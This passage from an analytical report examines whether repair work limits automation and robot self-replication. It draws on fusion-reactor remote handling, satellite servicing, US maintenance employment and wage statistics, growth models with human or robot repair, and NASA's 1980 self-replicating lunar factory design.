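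One power control unit was hard to replace because it had more than 36 densely packed connectors, and NASA had to refine a special tool several times before astronauts could swap the unit in 2002. On the last mission, in 2009, astronauts repaired two failed instruments, which NASA describes as the first such repairs in orbit. Crews on earlier missions had swapped whole instruments without opening them. To reach the failed electronics in one of the two instruments, an astronaut had to remove a handrail and then more than 100 small screws. When one of the handrail's bolts stripped, he tore the handrail off by hand.

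In 2004, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA planned to send a robot to Hubble instead of astronauts. An expert committee judged that the robot was unlikely to be ready in time and recommended sending astronauts. The committee was assessing the robots of that time against a deadline, so its conclusion is weak evidence of what a robot could do now.

Robots have worked well on spacecraft that engineers prepared for them. In 2007 the US military's Orbital Express mission used a robot arm on one satellite to transfer a battery and a computer to another, sometimes without human direction. Engineers had built both satellites for the test. On the International Space Station, a two-armed Canadian robot called Dextre, controlled from the ground, replaces external units. In 2014 it replaced a faulty camera on the station's robotic equipment.

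Commercial missions have mostly avoided opening satellites up. In 2020 and 2021, Northrop Grumman docked two spacecraft with ageing communications satellites. Each spacecraft gripped its satellite by the engine nozzle and took over steering, leaving the satellite's own systems as they were. The nozzle was useful because many satellites have a similar one, although it was not designed to be gripped.

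NASA planned a robotic mission, OSAM-1, to refuel a satellite not designed for refuelling. The robot would have had to cut through insulation and wires and unscrew caps to reach the fuel valves. NASA cancelled the mission in 2024, citing technical problems, cost and delay. It also said that the industry was moving away from refuelling unprepared spacecraft, which had left the mission without a committed partner. Satellite makers can avoid most of the cutting and unscrewing by fitting a standard refuelling port before launch.

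### Designing machines for robots to repair

In each of the successful cases, engineers dealt with much of the difficulty of the repair when they designed the machine, so they had to solve it only once. The robot then needed fewer skills and encountered fewer unexpected conditions.

JET's wall tiles show how detailed such design can be. An operator first rests a tile on pads that set its angle, then lowers it until guides steer two pegs into their holes. The bolts stay attached to the tile so they cannot fall into the vessel, and they spring back out of the way until the tile is in position. Each bolt's tip straightens the bolt before the threads meet, which makes jamming much less likely. Sykes and colleagues also kept the tightening force as low as the job allowed, because undoing a bolt in the vessel could take up to twice the force used to tighten it. The lower force makes a seized bolt,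 a standard example of hidden state, less likely.

Mascot could not hold steady against a strong twisting force, so Sykes recommends giving each component a feature close to the bolt for the tool to brace against. The bolts that attach the handling tool to a tile have left-handed threads, which lets the operator fasten the tile and release the tool without reversing the wrench.

Diagnosis can become easier too. When JET's equipment failed, it often displayed a message describing the fault's effect and what to do next. If that was not enough, an engineer only had to trace the fault to a replaceable unit. Most of the boom's joints have two motors with separate wiring, so engineers can compare the two motors' electrical resistance. Because the boom must never get stuck in the vessel, either motor can drive the joint alone if the other fails.

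#### What it costs

These features need space and cost money. David and colleagues found that tools for remote work need more room than hand tools, which machine designers often fail to appreciate. JET used over 100 special tools in 1998 and had to store, repair and decontaminate them. Extra parts can also fail. The boom had about 1,000 wires and 15,000 connections, and broken wires caused its only two serious delays.

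ITER's remote handling will cost much more. *Towards a Remote Handling Toolkit for Fusion*, from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, puts the cost of supplying and operating it at many hundreds of millions of dollars. Fusion for Energy's *F4E contract signed to deliver ITER assembly tools* describes a single framework contract worth 60 million euros, mainly for tools to assemble the reactor.

Engineers can also design a machine for one particular robot or for any capable robot. At JET, the only fixed interface between the vessel and the handling equipment was the size of the port, so engineers could change the inside of the vessel without rebuilding the booms. Much of ITER's handling equipment fits particular components more closely. When ITER's design changed in 2001, engineers had to rework the divertor's handling equipment substantially.

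In an ordinary factory, the extra design cost *d* of one machine is worth paying if

$$d < n \times s$$

where *n* is the number of repairs over the machine's life and *s* is the saving on each. Suppose a robot arm needs three motor swaps in 12 years, and an easier design saves two hours of labour each time at 50 dollars an hour. The design is then worth at most 300 dollars extra per arm. If the arm's failure stops a line that loses 5,000 dollars an hour, the same two hours are worth 10,100 dollars per repair, and the limit rises to 30,300. JET's willingness to pay is unsurprising, since Owen and Skilton put the cost of a stoppage at hundreds of thousands of pounds a day.

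Many manufacturers have little reason to spend even 300 dollars if the customer pays for repairs. Standards do not push them towards robots either. Galar points out that the maintainability standard published in 2025 covers access, testing and repair time but does not specify who or what will do the work, which he argues means people in practice.

#### Machines already in use

Most existing equipment was built for human hands, and owners will not replace a working paper mill so that a robot can reach its bearings. Galar accepts this and also argues that a task which is hard to do reliably by remote control will be impossible to automate safely. The work at JET gives some reason for less pessimism. Its operators did the divertor work reliably by remote control, including several jobs that nobody had designed for, so robot hands were not the limiting factor in those jobs. Automating them would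 require software that could take over the operators' judgement, and current AI is much better equipped to attempt that than anything available in 1998.

Robots can also work on gas mains and ageing satellites that were not designed for them. In both cases, engineers found a feature common to many of the old pipes or satellites and built a robot around it. Owners can sometimes add such features later, for example by sticking visual markers beside the bolts or recording modifications missing from the drawings. This would not help much with a one-off machine that has rusted in several places.

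The faster the stock of robots grows, the sooner older designs become a small share of it. Suppose that from now on every new industrial robot had a design that other robots could repair. At present rates, with installations equal to about 13 percent of the stock each year and about 4 percent leaving service, older designs would still make up roughly 28 percent of robots after ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, older designs would fall to an eighth within three years, even if none of them wore out. The power stations, mines and mills that supply the robots would probably be replaced more slowly, so people might still be repairing those long after robots could repair each other.

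## Maintenance employment where production has been automated

If repair is hard to automate, employment should hold up better among the people who maintain machines than among those who run them. US records show this pattern. But employers may hire more technicians because they own more machines or because robots cannot do repairs, so job counts alone cannot show whether repair is hard to automate.

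### Mechanics and production workers since 2006

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts three occupations that look after factory equipment. Industrial machinery mechanics diagnose and repair it, machinery maintenance workers do simpler servicing, and millwrights install, move and dismantle it. Production workers include assemblers, machine operators, welders and bakers. The table uses the Bureau's counts, with 2034 projections from its *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights* and *Employment by major occupational group*.

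| Year | Industrial machinery mechanics | All three maintenance occupations | Production workers | Production workers per maintenance worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 261,000 | 400,000 | 10.7 million | 27 |
| 2010 | 287,000 | 394,000 | 8.6 million | 22 |
| 2024 | 440,000 | 538,000 | 9.0 million | 17 |
| 2034 (projected) | 510,000 | 608,000 | 8.9 million | 15 |

The number of mechanics grew by 68 percent between 2006 and 2024, while the number of production workers fell by 16 percent. The growth in mechanics overstates the growth in repair work because the other two maintenance occupations shrank, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics says mechanics have been taking over tasks from maintenance workers. Total employment in the three occupations is a better measure, and it rose by 35 percent. The Bureau also revised its job categories during this period, so small changes mean little.

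Production employment fell by almost a fifth between 2006 and 2010, during a deep recession, then rose 5 percent by 2024 as factories installed many more robots. This timing does not fit the simple explanation that robots replaced production workers. Maintenance employment barely changed during the recession and grew 37 percent afterwards.

The United States had about 1.7 million fewer production jobs in 2024 than in 2006, and 138,000 more jobs in machinery maintenance. Even if automation had caused both changes, it would have created only about one maintenance job for every 12 production jobs it removed.

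The number of workers in some repair jobs has fallen. The United States had about 80,000 repairers of commercial and industrial electronics in 2006 but 65,500 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expects almost no growth by 2035. These workers fix equipment such as industrial controls, which automated factories use heavily. One possible reason is that plants now replace faulty control modules instead of repairing them.

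The Bureau of Labor Statistics' main count of machinery mechanics, which relies mostly on employers, rose from 402,000 in 2022 to 447,000 in 2025. But in the Bureau's *Employed full time* series, which comes from a survey of households, the number of full-time machinery mechanics fell from 380,000 to 302,000 over the same period. The household series leaves out part-time and self-employed mechanics, and few mechanics take part in the survey in any year. The employer figures are probably more reliable, but a gap this large makes the growth since 2022 less certain than the growth before it.

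### Projections to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of industrial machinery mechanics to grow by 17.8 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 446,900 to 526,600. In *Employment Projections* (2026), it projects that production employment will fall by 0.4 percent over the same decade while total employment rises by 3.5 percent. The Bureau attributes the fall in production jobs to automated machinery. In *Producing the goods of the future* (2026), it gives the same reason for expecting mechanics to add 41,200 jobs in manufacturing between 2024 and 2034, more than any other occupation.

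The Bureau's earlier projections for mechanics were too low. Projecting from 2006, it expected 284,000 mechanics in 2016, but the number had already passed that by 2010. Projecting from 2010, it expected 349,000 in 2020, and by 2022 the country had 402,000. The Bureau's projections from 2006 were less accurate for production workers than for mechanics. The Bureau expected 10.1 million production workers in 2016, but the recession had cut the number to 8.6 million by 2010.

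This record gives some reason to expect continued growth, but only if technology keeps advancing at roughly its past rate. The Bureau states this assumption and warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress becomes much faster. Its projections are therefore not evidence about a period in which robots learn to do repairs.

### Studies of firms and regions that adopted robots

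National employment totals reflect trade, recessions and changes in what people buy, as well as robots. Economists have tried to isolate the effect of robots by comparing places or firms that adopted many with similar ones that adopted few.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They predicted each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and from how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe, which reduces the risk of mistaking a local slump for an effect of robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. Routine manual workers, such as assemblers and machine operators, bore much of the loss.

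In Germany, by contrast, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues estimated that new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. They put the loss at about two manufacturing jobs for each robot installed between 1994 and 2014.

Anders Humlum's research on Denmark comes closer to separating production from maintenance because it links robot purchases to the records of individual firms and workers. After adopting robots, firms expanded output, laid off production workers and hired more "tech workers", a group that includes engineers, researchers and skilled technicians. Humlum estimated that robots accounted for about a quarter of the fall in production workers' share of Danish employment since 1990, but only 8 percent of the rise in tech workers' share.

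These studies are better evidence than national totals that robots replace production workers, but they are weak evidence about repair because none of their estimates isolates the people who fix machines. Humlum's category of tech workers, for example, includes both an engineer who programs a new welding line and a technician who repairs it, though a firm may need the engineer only while it installs the line.

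### Who works in highly automated plants

A lights-out factory can run without production staff, and so in principle without lighting. The robot maker FANUC has for years said that robots in its Japanese factories build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. This shows that the machines can run for a long time between visits, but not how much work the visits involve. Suppose a plant has 100 machines that each need 40 hours of repair a year. If the repairs can wait for a monthly stoppage, the plant can run unattended the rest of the time, but each stoppage will still take about 333 hours of labour, or a week's work for eight people.

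Factories described as almost fully automated often still employ a fair number of people. The New York Times reported in 2012 that a Philips factory in the Netherlands made electric shavers with 128 robot arms and several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many workers as at a sister plant in China. The workers included quality inspectors, so we can't tell from the total how many people repaired the robots.

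The New York Times reported in 2025 that Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, had about 1,000 robots and more than 160 robotics technicians, or roughly six robots per technician. If each technician works 2,000 hours a year, that comes to 320 paid hours per robot a year. The time spent on repairs must be far lower, because technicians also look after other equipment and spend much of their time travelling, waiting and fetching parts.

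The Shreveport warehouse employed about a quarter fewer people than it would have without the automation, according to the same report. Amazon says the warehouse needed 30 percent more reliability, maintenance and engineering staff. Automation there seems to have reduced total labour but increased maintenance labour, at least in the warehouse's early years, when faults may be more common.

Chip plants automated early because people bring in dust, which ruins chips. In modern plants, vehicles on overhead tracks carry silicon wafers between machines. The number of US workers operating chip-processing machines fell from 42,000 in 2006 to 21,000 in 2010, though the recession and the movement of production to Asia may explain much of the drop. Chip makers still want people to maintain the machines. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, warned in 2023 that 67,000 US chip jobs could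 go unfilled by 2030, 39 percent of them technician jobs.

### Claims of a technician shortage

Employers often say they cannot find enough technicians. If they are right, a shortage of repair workers may already be limiting how much machinery factories can use.

Huxiu reports that Jesh Ramesh, a former maintenance manager, describes an "automation paradox" in which a plant that automates to save on operators has to install more motors, sensors, bearings and belts, and then needs more of the technicians who are hardest to hire. He cites an estimate by Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute that US manufacturers could need 3.8 million new workers between 2024 and 2033 and fail to fill 1.9 million of the jobs. That estimate covers all manufacturing jobs, not just maintenance. In a survey shown with Huxiu's article, 29 percent of manufacturing executives named maintenance technicians among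 the hardest workers to recruit, compared with 31 percent for quality engineers and 34 percent for operators of AI and automation.

In a 2026 study of technicians, Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute found that the number of industrial machinery mechanics working in manufacturing had risen by 47 percent since 2010, or about 2.6 percent a year. They also estimated that employers might have to fill 2.3 million technician jobs between 2025 and 2030. However, their definition of a technician includes laboratory and quality technicians, as well as technicians in construction, retail and government. It covers 4.5 million workers, over eight times as many as the three machinery maintenance occupations.

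Job openings are also a poor measure of a shortage, because most of them arise when somebody retires or changes occupation. Deloitte's 2.3 million openings over five years equal about 10 percent of the technician workforce each year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 54,200 openings a year for machinery mechanics, maintenance workers and millwrights, which is also about 10 percent. Production occupations have a similar rate, with nearly 1 million openings a year, or 11 percent of the workforce, according to the Bureau, even though the number of production jobs is shrinking.

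Deloitte's forecast that technician jobs in manufacturing could grow six times as fast as production jobs should be read with similar care. The forecast extends each occupation's growth trend since 2010 by another five years. Production employment has grown so slowly over that period that even modest growth in technician jobs is several times faster. Deloitte also advises companies on adopting AI, which it recommends to manufacturers as a way to make up for the shortage of technicians.

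#### What wages show

If technicians were becoming scarcer, their pay should rise faster than other workers' as employers competed for them. The table compares median pay in May 2022 and May 2024. The 2022 figures come from CareerFitter's *Industrial Machinery Mechanic, Machinery Maintenance Worker, or Millwright*, which reproduces official figures, and the 2024 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

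| Occupation | Median pay, 2022 (dollars) | Median pay, 2024 (dollars) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinists and tool and die makers | 49,560 | 57,700 | 16.4% |
| General maintenance and repair workers | 44,980 | 48,620 | 8.1% |
| Welders | 47,540 | 51,000 | 7.3% |
| Machinery mechanics, maintenance workers and millwrights | 59,470 | 63,510 | 6.8% |
| Plumbers | 60,090 | 62,970 | 4.8% |
| Electricians | 60,240 | 62,350 | 3.5% |

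Machinery technicians' pay rose by 6.8 percent, slightly less than prices. Machinists, who make parts instead of repairing machines, did much better. In the previous year, technicians' median pay rose by only 90 dollars, while inflation exceeded 8 percent. Their median had been 59,380 dollars in May 2021, according to an archived edition of the Bureau's handbook, *industrial machinery mechanics and maintenance workers and millwrights*. For mechanics alone, Wagedex's *Installation, Maintenance, and Repair Occupations* gives a median of 64,520 dollars in May 2025, just 1.2 percent more than a year earlier.

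Median pay for mechanics and maintenance workers was 44,160 dollars in 2010, according to the archived *Industrial Machinery Mechanics and Maintenance Workers*. By 2024, the median for a slightly broader group that includes millwrights was 44 percent higher, close to the rise of about 46 percent for all US workers. Machinery technicians earn 38 percent more than production workers, but that may reflect longer training.

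Median pay can hide a shortage when experienced people retire. If a technician earning $80,000 leaves and an apprentice starts on $50,000, the median may fall even if the plant would have paid more for another experienced technician. Employers may also leave a job vacant instead of raising everyone's pay to fill it. These figures are compatible with a shortage of the most experienced technicians, but a severe and growing shortage of technicians overall is hard to reconcile with 14 years of only average pay growth.

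Vacancies in Britain do not point to a worsening shortage either. Enginuity's *skills insight engineering and manufacturing unpacked june 2026* (2026) reports that job postings have fallen by 47.9 percent from their 2023 peak for engineering technicians, and by 54.3 percent from their 2022 peak for assemblers and routine operatives. Demand for technicians has held up only slightly better than demand for production workers, although the technician category includes many people who do not repair machines.

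#### Farm machinery

In *A farmer shortage is forcing more automation in agriculture* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Larsgaard, who heads an association of farm equipment dealers, says that finding and keeping diesel technicians has been the dealers' main difficulty throughout his 20 years in the business. Broken machines pile up during planting and harvest, and technicians can charge farmers more because they are scarce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of farm equipment mechanics to grow about 11 percent, from 41,900 in 2025 to 46,400 in 2035.

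Part of this shortage is seasonal. Suppose 60 percent of a dealer's repairs arrive in 12 busy weeks and the rest over the other 40. A workshop with just enough technicians for the average week would receive 2.6 times as much work as it could handle in each busy week, and only about half a normal load for the rest of the year. Hiring for the peak would leave most of the technicians idle in winter. The same problem would arise with repair robots unless they could do other work between seasons.

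### Technicians per machine

The most useful figure for judging whether repair resists automation is human repair hours per machine. For a group of technicians who maintain one kind of machine, it is at most

$$h = \frac{T \times H}{M}$$

where *T* is the number of technicians, *H* is the hours each one works in a year and *M* is the number of machines. If the number of machines doubles while the number of technicians grows by 40 percent, the hours per machine fall by 30 percent. Growing employment can therefore go along with a steep fall in the labour each machine needs.

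Nobody appears to publish a long series of repair hours per industrial robot, but robot density can be roughly compared with maintenance employment. The United States had 176 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2015, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and 307 in the latest count that Huxiu gives, an increase of 74 percent in nine years. Employment in the three machinery maintenance occupations grew by only 37 percent over a longer period, from 2010 to 2024, so the country now has fewer maintenance workers per robot.

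The fall in maintenance workers per robot does not prove that each robot needs less repair. With 12.8 million manufacturing workers, 307 robots per 10,000 workers comes to about 393,000 robots. Manufacturers employ about half of the 538,000 machinery maintenance workers, so they have about 1.5 robots for each maintenance worker they employ. Most of these workers must spend most of their time on conveyors, pumps, presses and other machines. If robots took up 5 percent of their time in 2015 and 10 percent in 2024, the maintenance hours per robot could have risen even as workers per robot fell.

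Maintenance labor is easier to measure for wind turbines because turbine technicians work mainly on one kind of machine. In 2012 the United States had about 3,200 turbine technicians and 45,000 turbines, or 14 turbines per technician. In 2025 it had 11,800 technicians, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and roughly 75,000 turbines, or about six per technician. If each technician is paid for 2,000 hours a year, annual paid hours per turbine rose from about 140 to 315.

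Technicians per unit of generating capacity rose by around 40 percent, even though turbines became much larger. Some of the increase may be an artefact, because turbine technician was a new job category in 2012 and employers may have recorded some technicians under other titles. The turbines have also aged, and some technicians help build new ones. Even so, the figures give reason to doubt that repair labour per machine always falls as an industry grows.

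Maintenance labour in factories has also increased relative to output. US manufacturing output in 2024 was close to its 2006 level, while machinery maintenance employment was 35 percent higher. This fits Ramesh's argument that automated production depends more on technicians. Hours per machine could still have fallen, since factories may use many more machines to make the same quantity of goods.

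These trends all come from a period when robots could do almost no repairs. The growth in the number of mechanics shows that factories kept needing people for repairs while they automated production, but it is not evidence of how many mechanics they would need if robots could replace a motor or free a seized bolt.

Newer robots may also need less upkeep. FANUC advertises its CRX arms, which are light enough to work beside people, as needing no maintenance for eight years. The claim concerns scheduled servicing, such as replacing grease, so a collision or a damaged cable would still need a repair. Independent records of the hours technicians spend on these arms would be much better evidence than the advertisement, because they would include time spent on breakdowns.

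## Whether human repair work limits the growth of a robot workforce

The stock of industrial robots grows by 9 percent a year, and at that rate a shortage of technicians is mainly a problem for individual factories. If robots built more robots and the stock doubled every year, the number of technicians would quickly fall behind. Whether that would stop the growth depends on who does the repairs and whether owners need to repair the machines at all.

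### The growth rate before repair

Let *b* be the number of new machines that each existing machine builds in a year, and *d* the share of machines lost in a year. The net replication rate is

$$g = b - d$$

If *b* is 1 and *d* is 0.1, the net rate is 0.9 and the stock doubles about every 13 months. Both values are illustrative. A loss rate of 0.1 means machines last ten years on average, which is about when firms recommend refurbishing an industrial robot.

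The build rate is close to an estimate that Forethought reached in two ways. The first uses the output of US manufacturers, which in 2022 produced value equal to about 48 percent of the value of their physical capital. If all of this output had been new factories and machines, their capital would have doubled in about two years, and Forethought assumes that AI management could make factories two to four times as productive. The second considers a humanoid robot that costs 100,000 dollars and does 240,000 dollars' worth of manual work a year, partly by working day and night. It would pay for a copy of itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories lengthens this to a year or two, and using AI for the human office work included in the robot's price shortens it to about a year or less. The same note also gives a looser estimate of a few years for real conditions.

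The note's main text does not discuss repair or depreciation, so its doubling times are better read as estimates of *b* than of *g*. The correction for losses is small when growth is fast. Subtracting a 10 percent yearly loss lengthens the manufacturing doubling time from 2.1 years to 2.6, but would lengthen a four-year doubling time to almost seven.

### If only people can repair the machines

Suppose people have *L* hours a year for repairs, and each machine needs *h* of those hours to keep running. The number of working machines cannot exceed

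$$M_{\max} = \frac{L}{h}$$

If 6.1 million people each spend 1,800 hours a year on repairs, *L* is about 11 billion hours. The 6.1 million is an assumed figure, meant to approximate the number of people in US installation, maintenance and repair jobs, including car mechanics. These workers could maintain about 1.1 billion machines if each machine needed 10 hours of work a year, or about 55 million if each needed 200 hours.

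These limits are too high, because the same people already maintain cars, lifts and boilers. The 538,000 Americans who maintain industrial machinery could keep 97 million machines running if each needed 10 hours of work a year, or 4.8 million if each needed 200. Both figures for hours are assumptions. There are a little over 300 paid hours per warehouse robot or wind turbine, but they include much besides repair.

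If the stock grew by 90 percent a year from the roughly 393,000 robots in US factories, it would reach the lower ceiling of 55 million in under eight years and the higher ceiling of 1.1 billion in just over 12. Cutting repair hours from 200 to 10 would therefore delay the limit by less than five years. Growth would not slow much before then, because technicians limit the stock only once they are all busy, so the main warning might be rising wages for technicians.

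Each tenfold cut in *h* makes room for

$$\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$$

more doublings, or about 3.6 years of growth at this pace. If robots took over 90 percent of the repair hours, the shortage of people would return 3.6 years later than it otherwise would. If they took over 99 percent, it would return after about seven years. Partial automation delays the ceiling without removing it. To keep the ceiling ahead of the machines indefinitely with the same technicians, hours per machine would have to fall by 47 percent every year.

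A ceiling set by human repair work may not matter if something else stops growth first. With 10 billion robots, the 6.1 million repairers could give each one about 1.1 hours a year, which might conceivably be enough for a reliable machine. Forethought considers a far higher limit, estimating that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots. The same repairers could give each of those only 0.4 seconds a year, so growth on that scale would require machines that need essentially no human repair.

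### AI-directed human labour

The supply of repair hours is not fixed either. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to begin with a stage of AI-directed human labour, before robots can do most physical work. Manual workers would wear phones or other sensors so that AI could watch them work and advise them in real time. AI would also plan the work of whole factories and coordinate many people on one project.

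Forethought estimates that workers could become about twice as productive and firms about three times as well run. It also estimates that people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. It puts the combined gain in physical output at roughly tenfold, as a one-time increase. In the repair calculation, the first two gains lower *h* and the third raises *L*. If all three applied fully to repair, they would raise the ceiling tenfold and delay reaching it by 3.6 years.

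Little of the estimate is specific to repair. The doubling of individual productivity comes mainly from differences in pay and output between average and excellent workers, and the threefold gain comes from comparing average firms with the best. Even if maintenance technicians spent their whole day on hands-on work, their productivity would perhaps triple. Better planning alone is unlikely to achieve that, though faster diagnosis would help.

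On the other hand, assuming that the number of workers only doubles may be too cautious for repair. Repairers are a small part of the workforce, so their number could much more than double if other jobs disappeared. Robot owners would also have good reason to hire them. If a robot does $240,000 worth of work and needs 200 hours of repair each year, it would be worth repairing at any wage below $1,200 an hour, ignoring its other costs. The value of each robot's work would fall as robots became common, but for a while repair could pay better than almost any other job.

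However, high pay cannot give a newcomer ten years of experience. AI instructions might make up for some of the missing experience, as they seemed to for the novices who helped robots recover from failures. Even if the number of repair workers rose tenfold to 61 million, the machines would need all of them after another 3.6 years of growth.

### If robots repair robots

The result changes completely if robots can do all the repairs, even slowly. Suppose a robot takes *s* times as long as a person over the same repair and works *W* hours a year. Each machine then needs *sh* hours of robot time, which is a share *sh/W* of one robot's working year. The rest of the robots' time goes into building:

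$$g = b\left(1 - \frac{s h}{W}\right) - d$$

Let *s* be 10, the slow end of the range in laboratory tests, and *W* be 6,000 hours, or about 16 hours a day. If a machine needs 10 human hours of repair a year, a robot spends 100 hours on it, or 1.7 percent of its working year, and the growth rate falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. If a machine needs 200 human hours a year, robots spend a third of their time on repairs. The growth rate falls to 0.57, and the stock doubles every 19 months instead of every 13.

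Repair is then a drag on growth with no ceiling, because the number of repairers grows with the number of machines. The formula already includes repairs to the repair robots, since they are part of the stock. Growth stops only if repairs take up so much time that the robots left over cannot replace the machines that are lost, which happens when

$$h = \frac{W}{s}\left(1 - \frac{d}{b}\right)$$

In this example, that is 540 human hours per machine a year, or 5,400 hours of robot time. At 200 human hours per machine, robots could be up to 27 times slower than people before growth stopped.

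Human repair work limits growth more if robots build new robots slowly. If each robot built only 0.2 new ones a year, growth would stop when each machine needed 300 hours of human repair, instead of 540. At 200 hours, the robot workforce would grow 3 percent a year.

Spare parts and botched repairs would slow growth further. If each year every machine used up parts worth 5 percent of a new one, and robots ruined 5 percent of machines while trying to fix them, the growth rate at 200 hours per machine would fall from 0.57 to 0.47. The stock would still double in under two years.

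A much bigger assumption is that robots can do every necessary repair, however slowly. If a robot cannot free a seized bolt at all, adding more robots like it would not get the bolt out. If machines needed 200 hours of work a year and people still had to do 1 percent of it, each machine would take two human hours a year, and human labor would again cap the number of machines, at 5.5 billion. Roboticists treat self-repair as a goal, and Sartor and colleagues' list of 16 robot capabilities includes "internal monitoring, repair, and configuration". But robots have so far demonstrated only parts of such repairs, mostly on machines that engineers had prepared.

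### If owners discard broken machines

An owner who cannot get a machine repaired can scrap it and build another. If nobody repairs anything and the yearly loss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.25, machines last four years on average instead of ten. The growth rate is then 0.75, and the stock doubles every 15 months.

That is faster than the 0.57 achieved when slow robots do repairs that would take a human 200 hours per machine. Discarding machines lowers growth by 0.15 here, and robot repair lowers it by *bsh/W*. The two reductions are equal when repairs would take a human 90 hours per machine. Robot repair gives faster growth if machines need less work than that, and discarding them does if they need more.

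Owners would probably repair some broken machines and scrap others. If every machine broke down once a year and robots could fix 95 percent of the breakdowns, scrapping the rest would raise the annual loss rate only from 0.10 to 0.15. Robots would not have to learn the most difficult repairs, which would otherwise require human workers and so limit the number of robots again. Robots could also strip the scrapped machines for motors and other working parts.

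Discarding broken machines instead of repairing them works only if each machine builds at least one replacement, on average, before it fails. A machine that builds one new machine a year has to last an average of one year, while one that builds 0.2 a year has to last five. If the slower builders lasted only four years without repair, their number would shrink by 5 percent a year. The need for human repair therefore limits slow growth more than fast growth, at least for machines that owners can afford to throw away.

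#### Equipment that owners cannot sensibly discard

Scrapping a robot makes sense only when replacing it takes less work than repairing it. If one robot needs a year, or 6,000 working hours, to build another, then a repair that takes a person 20 hours and a robot 200 is still only a thirtieth of the work of building a replacement. It would be wasteful to scrap a nearly new robot arm over one such repair, though an arm near the end of its life might not be worth 200 hours.

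The difference is much greater for a dam, a blast furnace or a chip factory. Nobody would build a new power station because a cooling pump had seized. Buried pipes, tunnels and the wiring inside buildings are also hard to replace, because the new equipment usually has to go in the same place, and removing the old equipment may be harder than fixing it. Radioactive equipment has the same problem, as the work at JET showed. Some machines are also too scarce to scrap. If a single plant made the bearings for every robot, scrapping it would halt production everywhere until a new one was ready.

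Owners of large plants can still discard broken parts instead of repairing them. A power station's operator can throw away a seized pump, but somebody has to disconnect it, lift it out and connect a new one.

Disposable robots could therefore still depend on people to repair the power stations and mines that supply them. If this took only half an hour of human work a year for each robot, the 11 billion hours from the earlier example would support at most 22 billion robots, even if nobody ever repaired a robot. The half hour is illustrative, as there appears to be no published figure.

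### NASA's self-replicating lunar factory

Engineers have planned for repair in a self-replicating system before. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes an automated factory for the Moon that a team at the University of Santa Clara designed in 1980. A rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed" of mining robots, chemical plant, machine tools and computers. The seed would make parts from lunar soil and produce another 100 tons of its own equipment in a year.

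The team wanted the factory to copy itself partly so that replication could substitute for repair, as in the example of discarded machines. An ordinary automated factory would eventually fall into disrepair or become obsolete, and people would have to travel to the Moon to overhaul or replace it. A factory that built its own successors would mostly avoid this.

The 100-ton seed also included four tons of mobile robots for assembly and repair, each with heavy and light arms, cameras and a set of tools. According to an appendix, *LMF Assembly Sector*, a 1978 starship design had allowed for one-ton "warden" robots at a rate that implied one warden could service 100 tons of equipment for a century. The team allotted four robots to be cautious, and these also had to do the final assembly of new machines. Nobody had built the starship or the wardens, so the allowance is an engineering guess rather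 than evidence about repair labour.

The team also described how such machines might diagnose themselves. A machine could inspect its own structure, compare it with a stored description, and repair, rebuild or reject whatever did not match. This would catch a broken or missing part, but a worn bearing might look the same as a good one.

The team used the term *closure* for a system's ability to provide everything it needs to reproduce. Earlier studies of space factories had reached 90 to 96 percent closure by mass, with the remaining "vitamin parts", such as ball bearings and electronics, coming from Earth. The team's design procedure applied the same test to repair. Designers were to check whether the factory could repair all its subsystems, do enough repairs and do them fast enough, and to add machines wherever it could not. Each added machine might also need new parts and repairs. The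 team showed that the process of adding parts ends if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. Similarly, if robots do the repairs, each machine must need less than one robot's working time in repairs.

But the team's growth formula has no term for lost machines. In the formula, the number of factories doubles every year after a year of setup, so one factory becomes 512 after nine more years. The table applies the growth rates from the earlier examples to the same nine years.

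| Assumptions | Yearly growth rate | One becomes, after nine years |
|---|---|---|
| No losses and no repairs, as in NASA's formula | 1.00 | 512 |
| 10% yearly losses, with people doing all repairs | 0.90 | 323 |
| Robots do 10 hours' worth of human repair per machine | 0.88 | 298 |
| Nobody repairs, and losses rise to 25% | 0.75 | 154 |
| Robots do 200 hours' worth of human repair per machine | 0.57 | 57 |

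Small differences in the yearly growth rate compound into large differences in the number of factories. Slow robot repair, at 200 hours per machine, results in about a ninth as many factories as the original formula gives, 57 instead of 512. This delays growth more than it limits it, since the 57 factories would become 512 in about five more years.

According to the appendix, a robot that could assemble and repair any machine in the factory was well beyond the technology of 1980, and engineers would have to research it before they could design the factory. The appendix also cites a 1974 Japanese plan for "unmanned manufacturing". Its planners expected computers to run factories by 1980–1985 while people still controlled maintenance, and to take over maintenance by 2000–2005. They were right that maintenance would be automated later, but people still do most factory repairs more than 20 years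 after the date they set.

The lunar design had a fallback if full automation proved too difficult. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that the design team aimed for complete closure in materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily in information. Workers on Earth could control the machines remotely, or people could live in the factory and help it reproduce. Either arrangement would make human labor a limit on growth again, because every new factory would need more of it. If AI did the diagnosis and planning, people might have to step in only for unusual faults.

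### Repair as a weak link

A human ceiling on robots is a special case of an idea that economists have applied to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that all depend on one another. In its simplest form,

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

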